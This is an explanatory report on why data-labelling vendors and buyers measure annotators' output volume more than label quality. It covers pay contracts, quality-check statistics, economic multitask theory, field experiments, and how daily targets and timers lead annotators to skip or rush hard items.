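# Why data-labelling operations favour volume over label quality, and what feedback tied to model performance would require

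## How a data-labelling operation works

Data labelling, or data annotation, means attaching answers, called labels, to raw data so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. A label may be a box around a cyclist in a photograph, a mark showing which of two chatbot replies is better, or a page of legal advice from a practising lawyer. In training, software adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels. Developers also set aside some labelled data to test the model afterwards, so a wrong label can harm either training or testing.

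Annotators do the labelling. Some are employees of the company that builds the model, but a large industry supplies them from outside. There, the company building the model is the buyer, and it orders labels from a vendor, which recruits, pays and manages the annotators. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are among the best-known vendors. Dzieza and Field (2025), in *Feeding the machine*, put AI companies' spending on training data at more than $10 billion that year. This is a rough figure from investors and insiders, and about five buyers account for most of the spending.

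Labelling companies can easily count finished items, such as images or pairs of chatbot answers, but it is hard to observe how much each label improves the model. They usually manage the number of items closely and the labels' effect on the model loosely, if at all. This report examines why, and what would have to change before annotators' feedback and pay could depend on that effect.

### Kinds of work

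Image labelling was the first of these jobs to reach a large scale. Thousands of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled pictures of dogs and cats for pennies. Self-driving cars then created demand for more exact labels, which annotators make by drawing a rectangle around every stop sign and traffic cone in a street scene. When a rectangle is too coarse, annotators trace the object's outline instead, as a vendor's staff did for *SAM 3* (2025), a Meta model that finds and outlines objects in pictures.

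Chatbots brought preference labelling, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same question, such as how to treat a burn, and marks the better one. The developer trains a second model on many such choices to predict what people will like, then uses its predictions to reward the chatbot during training. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes the skill as judging whether text is clear, accurate and well structured, which is close to what an editor does. Judging answers about burns also requires medical knowledge.

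A choice between two answers shows little about why one is better, and buyers now pay professionals to explain. A doctor or lawyer writes an ideal answer and a rubric, which is a list of criteria for scoring any answer to the same question. In an example OpenAI published in a medical benchmark, a model asked about an unresponsive neighbour earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and is scored on 16 further criteria. Dzieza and Field report that a single rubric can take ten hours or more to write, and a buyer may order tens or hundreds of thousands of them for one training run.

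An annotator may also start from a pre-label, a draft label produced by a model. For example, the software might draw a box around a parked van, which the annotator then accepts or widens to include the wing mirror. In-house staff did similar work for *SupChain-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on supply-chain management. They received candidate questions with answers, fixed unclear wording and removed anything ambiguous or unverifiable. An item was kept only if every reviewer approved it.

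Buyers still order the older jobs alongside the newer ones, so one "item" can take from a few seconds to more than a day of work.

### One batch, from order to training

Suppose a carmaker finds that its driving model misses cyclists at dusk. Its engineers pick 20,000 dusk images, write guidelines on where the box around a cyclist should begin and end, and send both to a vendor. The vendor knows only what the carmaker chooses to pass on about the mistakes that prompted the order. There may also be more than one contract between the carmaker and the annotator. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), an interview study of labelling for self-driving cars, covered a carmaker, three suppliers that sell to carmakers (Tier 1) and two that sell to those suppliers (Tier 2). Some of the annotation and quality staff in the study worked for Tier 2 suppliers.

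The vendor trains annotators, divides the images among them and usually sets a target rate, the number of items it expects each person to finish in an hour or a day. The annotator sees the image, the guidelines and often a clock, and may see little else. Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of data workers for *You Could Be Next*, a 2026 feature in The Verge. Many of them had worked for Mercor. They knew each project by a code name and the buyer only as "the client", and monitoring software timed one of them to the second.

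Some images don't fit the guidelines. For example, an annotator may not know whether to label a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist. The annotator asks the vendor, who asks the buyer. For *SAM 3*, Meta's researchers answered such questions in a spreadsheet, met the vendor every week and kept adding difficult cases to the guidelines.

Finished images then go to checkers. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) recommend labelling in batches, evaluating each one and, if it falls short, retraining the annotators, clarifying the guidelines or sending the batch back for correction. Vendors can require several rounds of review. For *StarFlow* (2025), a project on turning sketches of workflows into structured files, every annotation had to pass at least three independent review stages. The buyer may also check the work, as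 Meta's researchers did when they inspected the output of both the vendor's annotators and its quality team.

By this stage the vendor can have a detailed record of how many items each annotator finished, how long they spent and what errors were found. The buyer has the labels but knows much less about the annotators, and may not even know what they were paid. *AIMS.au* (2025), a project that labelled companies' statements on modern slavery, could only estimate that annotators earned a fair wage after the vendor took its costs.

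Finally, the engineers add the labels to the training data, train the model and test it on dusk images they had kept aside. The buyer sees the score, which reflects the whole batch together with all the other training data. Annotators learn of it indirectly, if ever. In Dzieza's account, an AI company pauses a project while it examines how a batch affected the model, then orders more, changes the instructions or drops the work. To the annotator, this looks like an empty task screen. Fowler, a screenwriter whose essay on such jobs Longreads excerpted, worked on seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, and every one ended abruptly.

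### Ways of paying

A piece rate is a fixed payment for each finished item, however long it takes. At ten cents an image, an annotator who finishes 60 an hour earns $6 and one who finishes 120 earns $12. The annotator earns no more for an image that needs three minutes than for one that needs ten seconds. With an hourly wage, the annotator's pay doesn't depend on speed, but the vendor bears the cost of slow work and so has a reason to time people. Salaried staff earn the same in a slow week as in a fast one, unless a manager sets a target rate.

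The buyer's payment to the vendor is agreed separately from the annotators' pay and need not take the same form. Meta's researchers, for instance, left the hourly wage of the *SAM 3* annotators to the vendor. In *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, a guide that grew out of a Bloomberg workshop with more than 30 annotation managers, Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020) advise buyers to consider the vendor's payment terms carefully. Paying by the transaction may speed up the work, they warn, while a flat rate with quality metrics may produce better labels. This is the opinion of experienced managers, not an experimental finding. Still, Dzieza describes a similar pressure on workers paid by the hour. When a buyer's new instructions make a task slower than the vendor had budgeted for, the vendor cuts pay or tries to get workers to move faster.

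Advertised hourly pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate for a civil rights attorney. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, based on vendors' public job boards, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised $300 to US residents, while Volga Partners, a smaller firm, advertised $24. Workers probably earn less than these rates suggest, because some of their hours are unpaid. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on US data workers, lists waiting for work and unpaid training among the reasons they struggle to make ends meet.

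### Checking the labels

Even famous datasets contain many mistakes. Klie and colleagues cite estimates that 5.8% of labels are wrong in ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, and up to 30% in GoEmotions, a collection of online comments sorted by emotion. Operations mostly look for errors by using gold questions, measuring agreement between annotators, and reviewing a sample of the labels.

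A gold question is an item with a known correct answer, mixed into the ordinary work. Gold questions measure how often an annotator gets known answers right, but they miss mistakes on any type of item that the gold set leaves out. The vendor for *AIMS.au* used a version of this check, periodically giving annotators unseen documents from a test set to see whether their work stayed consistent.

Agreement measures how often annotators who work separately give the same item the same label, and it misses any error that they share. The raw percentage can also flatter. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 comments as abusive and have only one comment in common. They agree on that one and on the 81 that neither marked, which makes 82%. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out the usual correction, Cohen's kappa:

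κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. In the example P_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is zero. The two annotators agree no more than if they had marked comments at random. A low score can come from carelessness, but as James notes, the instructions may instead be too vague or the question may be a matter of taste.

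In a sample review, a senior person rechecks some of the finished items. This measures the share of errors in the sample, as the reviewer judges them, and misses any errors outside it. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, project leads rechecked at least 15 of every 100 items, chosen at random, and sent the corrections to the annotators with short explanations. Even if 10 of the 100 labels were wrong, a random sample of 15 would miss all of them about 18% of the time. Klie and colleagues examined 591 publications on text datasets and found that samples tend to be too small for sound conclusions about error rates. They judged quality management good or excellent in most of the publications they annotated, and subpar in 30%.

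An annotator who draws a perfect box around a cyclist in full daylight will pass all of these checks, but the box adds almost nothing to a model that already finds such cyclists without fail. A buyer can partly predict how much a label will add from model uncertainty, the model's own estimate of how likely its output on an item is to be wrong. If a model gives "cyclist" a probability of 0.98 in a daylight image, its uncertainty is 0.02; if it gives 0.55 in a dusk image, its uncertainty is 0.45. This estimate can be badly off. For example, the same model may give "cyclist" a probability of 0.98 when the object is a road sign.

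Performance-linked feedback is information or pay that depends on how an annotator's labels affect or expose the model's errors. For example, an annotator might learn that 40 of the boxes they drew last week were on cyclists the model had missed, and receive a bonus for them. By contrast, the vendor's annotators on *SAM 3* got ordinary individual feedback on whether their labels followed the guidelines, which Meta's researchers credit with reducing repeat errors. To tell the annotator about the 40 cyclists, someone would have to match the buyer's list of the model's errors with the vendor's record of who labelled which image.

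## Why buyers and vendors measure volume

A vendor can count finished boxes as soon as an annotator submits them, at almost no cost. *Experiment*, a post by the labelling company Kognic, describes a system that turns such counts into points: 5 for a rectangle, 10 for a three-dimensional box and 20 for completing the task. An annotator who draws ten rectangles in a street scene and completes the task earns 70 points. The software shows annotators their points for the current task as they work and updates their progress towards a daily target every ten minutes.

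Measuring quality takes a second person's time. In Kognic's example, an annotator labels 200 objects, a reviewer rechecks 80 of them and finds 4 errors, and the annotator gets a quality score of 95%. The count of 200 is exact, but the 95% is a rough estimate, because with only 80 objects checked, the annotator's usual accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 98%. To narrow that range to two percentage points either way, the reviewer would have to recheck about 450 objects for each annotator.

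Even a full review shows only whether the labels follow the guidelines. Their effect on the model appears later, often months later, in a single score for the whole batch. It would be hard to specify in a contract how much of that score is due to someone who labelled 400 of the carmaker's 20,000 dusk images. But both sides can easily agree on whether the vendor delivered 20,000 labelled images.

### A worker with two tasks

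*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic analysis of jobs in which an employer wants a worker to do two things but can measure only one. Its main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. It also mentions production workers on piece rates, who may raise output by letting quality fall.

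For an annotator, let t₁ be the effort that goes into finishing items and t₂ the effort that goes into getting each one right. The employer sees only the count, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is luck, such as a run of easy images. Pay follows a straight line:

w = αx + β

Here β is a fixed wage and α is the extra pay for each unit of measured output. A flat wage means α = 0. The annotator weighs the expected pay against the burden of the effort, C(t₁, t₂), and the risk that luck will affect their income. They speed up until the added burden of working faster would outweigh the extra pay. Care earns nothing extra, so they take only as much as they would willingly take unpaid. If hurrying makes care more tiring, a higher α produces more items and less care.

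Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the rate that is best for the two parties together:

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on speed, and B₂ is the value of a little more care. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each kind of effort becomes more tiring, and C₁₂ measures how much each makes the other more tiring. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much care an annotator drops for each extra unit of speed, so the numerator is the value of speed minus the value of the care lost to it. The denominator lowers the rate when the annotator dislikes risk (r) and the count depends heavily on luck (σ²).

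Suppose the count reflects effort exactly, so that σ² is zero and the formula's denominator is 1. A unit of speed is worth $1 to the employer and a unit of care is worth $2. If speed did not reduce care, the best rate would be $1. If each unit of speed reduces care by a quarter of a unit, the best rate falls to 50 cents, and if it reduces care by half a unit, the best rate is zero. The employer should then pay a flat wage, even though it can count the output perfectly. If speed reduces care by more than that, the formula gives a negative rate, which means charging workers for speed.

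The result is starker when time spent on one task replaces time spent on the other. An annotator who is content to work six hours a day has no reason to prefer speed to care on a flat wage, and will divide the hours as the employer asks. Even a tiny piece rate makes an hour of speed pay more than an hour of care, so the annotator puts all six hours into speed. If labels made without care are worthless to the buyer, the flat wage is better. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a result of this form for a home-repair contractor, even one who doesn't mind risk.

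Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit, and so will do some careful work without extra pay. Much depends on this assumption, because someone who disliked every minute would do nothing for a flat wage unless a manager stepped in. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that employers can use restrictions instead of incentives when performance is hard to measure. The software that monitors hourly annotators looks like an example.

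They also suggest splitting jobs, giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. They concede that this may be impossible for speed and attention to detail. An annotator drawing a box, for example, has to be both quick and accurate in the same movement. A more recent model of preference labelling, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), avoids this conflict by fixing the number of labels and letting the annotator choose only their quality.

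### How workers responded to volume pay

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) found that factory workers in China behaved much as the theory predicts. Management could see only the quantity produced, and the researchers hired inspectors to check quality in secret. Workers who were offered a bonus for quantity produced more, but at lower quality. The effect was much stronger among workers on a flat base wage than among those already on a piece rate, who presumably had been hurrying before the bonus. An earlier version of the paper, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, reports a sample of 126 workers and more than 2,200 observations.

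*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that is closer to data labelling. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at graphs of a star's brightness and drew boxes around the dips that a passing planet would cause. Some graphs contained simulated dips, so the researchers knew many of the right answers. They randomly assigned 356 workers to be paid by the graph, by the box or by the minute, at rates meant to produce similar hourly earnings. Pay did not depend on accuracy. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's pay rates and averages.

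| Pay | Seconds per graph | Dips found | Boxes that were correct | Cost per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents per graph | 21 | 45.4% | 66.0% | 3.3 cents |
| 1.97 cents per box | 28 | 48.5% | 63.5% | 3.7 cents |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 49.7% | 71.3% | 4.6 cents |

Workers paid per graph were the fastest and missed the most dips. They found by far the fewest dips on the hardest graphs. Workers paid per box drew about 1.9 boxes per graph, compared with roughly 1.4 in the other two groups, and a larger share of their boxes were wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about points per box, although Kognic describes its points as a measure of productivity, not as pay.

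Paying workers by the minute cost about 40% more per graph than paying them by the graph, and they found about 9% more of the dips. Workers paid by the minute found by far the most dips on the easy graphs, but those paid by the box did better on the hardest ones. A buyer who can tolerate some missed dips might reasonably choose the cheaper per-graph rate.

The experiment also gives some evidence that people take care without being rewarded for it. Many workers stopped early because they doubted the quality of their answers. Some feared that Mao and colleagues would reject their work and damage their record on the site, but others seemed concerned about giving the researchers bad data.

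### Who gains when annotators speed up

Who profits from faster work depends on how the buyer pays the vendor and how the vendor pays the annotator. In each of these invented contracts, an annotator speeds up from 12 items an hour to 15. At the starting speed, the buyer pays $2 an item, the annotator earns $18 an hour, and the vendor keeps $6 an hour.

| Contract | Annotator's hourly pay | Vendor's hourly margin | Buyer's cost per item |
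|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays $2 an item, annotator gets $1.50 an item | $18 → $22.50 | $6 → $7.50 | $2 → $2 |
| Buyer pays $2 an item, annotator gets $18 an hour | $18 → $18 | $6 → $12 | $2 → $2 |
| Buyer pays the $18 hourly wage plus a one-third fee | $18 → $18 | $6 → $6 | $2 → $1.60 |

When the buyer pays the vendor per item and the vendor pays annotators per item, both the vendor and the annotators gain from speed. Mercor warns in its guide for buyers that annotators paid this way rush through instructions and skip hard tasks in favour of easy ones. The vendor has reason to find the cheapest labour, review as little as possible and keep quiet about both. Mercor adds that agreeing a price per task can take weeks, and that the buyer's instructions will almost certainly change within a month, so the two sides have to negotiate again.

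If the vendor charges by the item but pays annotators by the hour, it keeps the whole gain from faster work. In the example, a 25% increase in speed doubles its margin, while a drop to 9 items an hour eliminates it. micro1, another vendor, says this gives vendors a strong reason to hurry annotators and stretch the agreed quality terms. It advises buyers who pay a flat rate per task to ask how the annotators are paid.

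In 2023, workers at Appen and Accenture told Bloomberg that they reviewed answers from Google's Bard chatbot very quickly, some for as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. The rush could have come from a contract of this kind or just from Google's deadlines.

Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer covers the annotator's wage and adds a percentage for the vendor. The vendor gains nothing by hurrying annotators, but it earns more when they work longer or have higher wages, and Mercor admits that a vendor may recommend people who are overqualified for the job. micro1 advises buyers to compare annotators' hours with the project average. Both companies sell on hourly terms, so their advice is also a sales pitch, and neither backs it with a trial. The general idea has some academic support. Holmstrom and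 Milgrom cite work by Laffont and Tirole that explains cost-plus contracts in procurement partly by concern for quality, although a percentage of the wage bill pays the vendor no more for good labels than for bad ones.

Mercor also lists mixed pay schemes, each with a drawback. A cap on paid time per task discourages dawdling, but it also discourages annotators from taking complex tasks that would exceed it. A bonus per task on top of an hourly wage restores some of the incentive to rush. Higher pay for harder tasks requires someone to decide which tasks are hard, and annotators will dispute those decisions.

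### A pay formula from 2026

Few projects publish their rates in full. One that does is a set of more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages, which Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, built to test what models know about particular countries. Native speakers who supplied new questions could choose between money and co-authorship of the paper. For up to 2,000 questions, the payment was:

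P = N × (r + b) × m

N is the number of questions with answers. The rate r is 50 cents for a contribution of 300 to 500 questions, 60 cents for 501 to 800, 65 cents for 801 to 1,200 and 70 cents for 1,201 to 2,000. The bonus b is 5 cents if the contributor had to extract the questions from the exam by hand, and zero otherwise. The multiplier m is 1.05 for questions from one or two subjects and 1.10 for three or more. Beyond 2,000 questions, each additional 1,000 adds a flat $50, or 5 cents a question.

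The higher rate applies to the whole contribution, so pay jumps at each threshold. A contributor who covers one subject and does no hand extraction earns $262.50 for 500 questions and about $315.63 for 501, so the last question adds about $53. For 2,000 questions, the same contributor earns $1,470. Covering three subjects instead of one would add $70.

The formula doesn't account for how hard a question is for a model, so a question about a little-known local instrument earns the same as one about a famous battle. The bonus for variety is based on school subjects, not on difficulty. Yet the four leading commercial models that Romanou and colleagues tested scored on average 14.5 percentage points lower on knowledge found mainly in local sources than on widely documented regional facts.

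Volume pay is easier to defend here than for labelling cyclists at dusk. The questions came from existing exams, and native speakers checked the extracted text against the original documents. Contributors also had less to decide than someone judging where a blurred bicycle ends. The rising rate may also make sense, since one person who contributes 2,000 questions in a rare language is probably easier to recruit and manage than four people who contribute 500 each.

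### Scale AI's work for Google

Measuring volume fails badly when a vendor pays for submissions faster than it can read them. In 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported on internal Scale AI documents about Bulba Experts, a programme meant to supply specialists to train Google's AI systems. According to Landymore's summary of the report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the programme between March 2023 and April 2024 with what the documents described as spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes."

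Former contractors told Inc. that many of these people still got paid because Scale had too few staff to catch them. Some who were caught came back by hiding their location. The work often required an advanced degree, but a former manager who reviewed submissions said nobody checked. The same manager recalled that the department that assigned workers put 800 spammers on one team. Scale's countermeasures were crude. The company told staff to run entries through a detector for AI-written text, and in memos it called for blocking or removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan.

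Scale AI spokesperson Joe Osborne said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery to customers, in a statement reproduced in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025). Both accounts could be partly true, since Scale may have paid for a great deal of gibberish and then filtered most of it out before Google saw it. How much got through is not publicly known.

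The case is better evidence against hiring quickly and paying before anyone has checked the work than against piece rates. Landymore doesn't report whether Scale paid these contributors by the item or by the hour, and someone can submit nonsense under either arrangement.

### The case for paying by volume

A fixed price per item makes the bill predictable. At $2 an item, the carmaker's 20,000 images cost $40,000 however long the labelling takes. At $24 an hour, fee included, the same images cost $40,000 if annotators finish 12 an hour and about $53,000 if they finish 9. Even micro1, which argues for hourly contracts, says a flat rate makes costs very predictable.

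Piece rates also reward people who are fast and good. *Should You Pay Per Task or By Hour?*, a guide by the vendor Pareto, gives the example of 1,000 images that should take 40 hours to label. An expert who is paid per task and finishes in 20 hours earns twice as much per hour as they would on an hourly wage. Pareto reports that the expert annotators it surveyed strongly preferred pay per task, but gives no figures. It also argues that hourly pay encourages people to work slowly on purpose. Pareto has a service to sell too, but it accepts that hourly pay suits complex or changing work and annotators who are still learning.

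The evidence that piece rates raise output is firmer. Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, ran an experiment in a tree-planting firm and estimated that workers were 20% more productive on piece rates than on fixed wages. A gain that large would matter to any buyer of labels if quality held up.

Whether workers paid by the piece maintain quality seems to depend on checking. Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013), in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, hired students in Shenzhen to type in survey questionnaires. The students earned 50 yuan a day for seven working days, then 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, less a fine for errors if a manager checked their work. Someone who completed 50 questionnaires with a 4% error rate would lose 6% of the day's pay if checked. Managers checked half of the morning shift each day and a tenth of the afternoon shift.

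After the change, errors rose in the lightly checked shift and fell in the closely checked one, where output stayed roughly steady. Under the flat wage, close checking had been associated with lower output and no fewer errors. All 59 students moved to the piece rate at the same time, so practice may explain part of the change within each shift, but it doesn't easily explain why errors moved in opposite directions. Heywood and colleagues conclude that employers need not fear piece rates if they combine them with enough monitoring. Their own monitoring was unusually easy because another firm had already typed in and checked the same questionnaires, so a computer could compare the two versions, whereas a vendor labelling new images has no existing labels to compare against.

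## How daily targets and timers steer annotators to easy items

For annotators on a salary or an hourly wage, the pressure to work fast comes from a target rate or a timer on each item. *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) describes in detail how annotation companies set such targets. Between December 2020 and July 2021, the researchers interviewed 25 annotators in India, 10 industry experts who ran or managed annotation work in countries including India, Kenya and Nepal, and 12 practitioners, mostly machine-learning engineers, who relied on the labels. Most of the annotators had labelled images and video for self-driving cars, nearly all of them as salaried staff.

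### How companies set and raised targets

Annotators had no say in their daily targets. Often a team lead set the target based on experience of past projects and the client's deadline. Other companies gave a random sample of the new images to their best, average and worst performers, or to a whole team, and used the average speed as the target. If the three performers finish 60, 45 and 30 images in a day, the target is 45, and the slowest performer will miss it by a third at that pace.

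Companies commonly raised the target as soon as most annotators could reach it. One annotator's target went from 30 images a day to 40, then 50, then 65. Some increase is reasonable, because people get faster with practice. Another annotator sped up dramatically after spending two weeks working out keyboard shortcuts that the company's training had left out. But if a company raises the target whenever most annotators meet it, the increases will stop only when many annotators can't keep up.

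Corrections did not count toward the daily target. A quality analyst checked the day's images and sent back the mistakes, which the annotator had to fix first thing the next morning, on top of the new target. Wang and colleagues don't give the companies' reason, but presumably the companies had already counted those images once. The rule gives annotators a reason to be careful, since they lose time fixing any mistake the analyst catches. It also makes difficult images less attractive, because annotators are more likely to make mistakes on them. Some rework wasn't the annotators' fault, as when one client rejected a batch because they had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original guidelines.

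The companies also required the same number of images per day regardless of how much work each image took. In semantic segmentation, the annotator assigns every part of a street scene to a category, such as road, tree or pavement, and has to follow the edges precisely. Drawing boxes around a few cars is much quicker. Several annotators told Wang and colleagues that they preferred easy tasks, and that the "good tasks" were the ones that took less time. Wang and colleagues attribute this preference to unrealistic targets rather than laziness.

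One annotator said that nobody commented when people missed the target, but they still had to finish the work. The same annotator described 10- or 11-hour days, and none of the annotators received pay for extra hours. Those who consistently met the target were praised in meetings or emails but got no bonus.

Wang and colleagues held the interviews by video during the pandemic and could not watch anyone work. Their study is good evidence that annotators preferred quick images, but it doesn't show that they labelled the slow ones badly. The companies checked every label at least once, and the data they delivered was usually around 98% accurate. Annotators may have dealt with much of the pressure by working late.

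### Easy and hard images in an eight-hour day

A simple example with invented times shows what a rising target does. An easy image takes 4 minutes to label with full care and a hard one takes 15. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, so with a target of N images, the largest share of hard images that an annotator can label with full care is:

h = (480/N − 4) / 11

Here 480/N is the average time available per image, and 11 is the number of extra minutes that a hard image needs.

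| Daily target | Minutes available per image | Largest share of hard images | Hard images in the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16.0 | 100% | 30 |
| 40 | 12.0 | 73% | 29 |
| 50 | 9.6 | 51% | 25 |
| 65 | 7.4 | 31% | 20 |

When the daily target rises from 40 to 65 images, the company gets 25 more images a day, but the number of hard images that the annotator can label properly falls from 29 to 20. Those 20 are 31% of the higher target, and the share drops to 24% if the annotator also has to spend 50 minutes fixing the previous day's mistakes.

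Measuring speed on an unrepresentative sample can produce an impossible target. If a fifth of the sample images are hard, the average image takes 6.2 minutes and an annotator can finish 77 a day. If half the images in the real batch are hard, the average is 9.5 minutes and the same annotator can finish only 50.

In principle, a company could solve this by counting each hard image as 3.75 easy ones (the ratio of 15 minutes to 4), so that an hour spent on either kind counted equally towards the target. But someone would have to decide which images are hard before anyone has labelled them. Kognic's points are higher for a three-dimensional box than for a rectangle, but they don't adjust for whether the cyclist inside the box is blurred.

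### Skipping, hurrying and guessing

Suppose an annotator has a target of 65 images and receives 32 hard ones, which take 15 minutes each to label carefully, and 33 easy ones, which take four. Labelling them all carefully would take 10 hours and 12 minutes. To finish in eight hours, the annotator could skip 12 of the hard images and take 12 more easy ones. They could also spend just under 11 minutes on each hard image, or label 22 of the hard images carefully and spend a minute guessing at each of the other 10.

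For the buyer, a skipped image is probably the least harmful of these. A manager can see that the label is missing and give the image to someone else, whereas a guess looks like any other label in the file. If annotators skip many images, those images also show where the guidelines are weak.

The options open to an annotator depend on the form of pay and on who chooses the items.

| Arrangement | Can the annotator avoid hard items? | What does the annotator gain by hurrying or guessing? |
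|---|---|---|
| Piece rate, annotator chooses the work | Yes, and it usually pays to do so | More pay, unless a check catches it |
| Piece rate, vendor assigns the work | Only if the software has a skip button, or by quitting | More pay, unless a check catches it |
| Hourly wage with a time limit per item | Sometimes, by skipping or passing the item on | A better speed record and fewer unpaid minutes |
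| Salary with a daily target | Rarely, because a team lead hands out the images | Going home on time |
| Hourly wage with no target or timer | It makes no difference to pay | Nothing |

In Mao and colleagues' study, workers paid per graph missed dips on the hardest graphs, which is some evidence that they hurried. But people also make more mistakes on hard items in general. In an experiment on labelling faces, for example, accuracy was lower for images with more faces. Guessing is difficult to measure because a wrong label doesn't show whether the annotator tried.

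### Measured abandonment

Skipping is easier to study on open platforms, where workers choose their tasks. These platforms normally report only finished work, so Han, Roitero and colleagues (2019), in *All Those Wasted Hours*, logged unfinished work on their own server. Workers on the platform Figure Eight had to read eight documents, rate how relevant each was to a topic and justify every rating in writing. They completed 7,067 of these tasks and abandoned 11,563. In two-thirds of the abandoned tasks, the worker left before rating any documents. Han and colleagues think that many of these workers read the instructions and decided the pay did not justify the effort.

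Difficulty also seems to have affected abandonment. On one topic, 39% of abandonments came after the worker had rated all eight documents, failed the quality checks and started again, compared with 9% across all topics. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the documents on that topic were particularly hard to judge.

A smaller controlled experiment offered 100 tasks in each of several versions. When workers earned 30 cents for rating six documents and faced no quality checks, the abandonment rate was 47%. Cutting the pay to 10 cents raised the rate only to 52%, but adding quality checks raised it to 92%. Some of that increase probably came from workers who failed the checks and gave up.

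This isn't necessarily bad for the buyer, because the checks may have driven away people whose work the buyer wouldn't have wanted. In the large study, workers who completed the task agreed with experts' ratings far more than workers who abandoned it did. Average agreement was 0.74 for those who finished and 0.33 for those who didn't, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

But checks can discourage people from taking on work where the right answer is uncertain. Han and colleagues surveyed 100 workers on each of two platforms about why they abandon tasks. On Figure Eight, nearly a third mentioned subjective tasks, because they couldn't tell how the buyer would judge their answers, and 28% mentioned threats to their accuracy record. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, only 1% mentioned subjectivity, while 62.5% mentioned poor pay for the work involved. The Figure Eight responses suggest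 that checks could also deter people from preference labelling, where reasonable people often disagree about which chatbot answer is better.

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) reports a similar effect from strict standards. When workers could see their accuracy rating and needed 96% to have their work accepted, 200 of 267 stopped once they fell below that threshold. When the threshold was 70%, almost all of the 300 workers continued even if they fell below it, and many brought their rating back above 96%. Each worker's accuracy was consistent whatever the threshold, so the stricter rule mostly affected who stayed.

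Difficulty is often the main reason workers give for quitting. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), a study of people searching computer code for faults, 69 of the 106 workers who gave a reason for leaving said the task was too difficult, and 11 said it was too long. Length may have mattered more in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), where 2,742 workers started a task that involved assessing statements and filling in questionnaires. Only 11% completed it and 75% abandoned it. The abandonment rate was 18% higher than in an earlier task with fewer questions, although the two tasks also differed in other ways.

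All of these studies measured people leaving a whole task, which is a coarser choice than skipping the dusk images in a batch and labelling the daylight ones. They also provide little evidence about salaried annotators, who can't return a task to a public list.

### Timers and unclear ratings in the United States

The union survey of US data workers found that many skip tasks within a job when the time allowed is too short. The Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 people between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of this group felt that the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally, and 33% did so frequently every week.

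The timer can also affect pay. A worker at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, although the video might be three hours long. If the check took ten minutes, the worker expected to be paid for five. A former worker on Outlier, a platform for AI training work, said that on certain projects, workers who went over a task's time limit, such as one hour, earned nothing because the task expired. On one project, workers had two hours to provoke a model into making a mistake, and if they failed, they went unpaid. They could therefore lose pay for testing the model on something it does well, which they can't know in advance.

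Expired tasks were a familiar problem on older platforms. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) found that workers spent a median of 4.5 minutes a day on tasks that timed out before they could be paid. That is a small loss when each task pays a few cents, but a single expired task on Outlier could cost a worker an hour's pay.

Many workers also didn't know what standard they had to meet. Only 14% found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. One worker who used several platforms complained that work was rejected without explanation, which made it impossible to improve. Workers in that position can still see the timer, so speed may be the only requirement they know how to meet.

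Removing the option to skip can make the problem worse. According to the union report, Google used to encourage people rating its Gemini model to skip specialised answers if they lacked the expertise. In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead. Andrew Lauzon, a rater at the vendor GlobalLogic, said that when raters checking a Google model didn't know something, managers told them to ask Gemini and move on instead of spending an hour on research.

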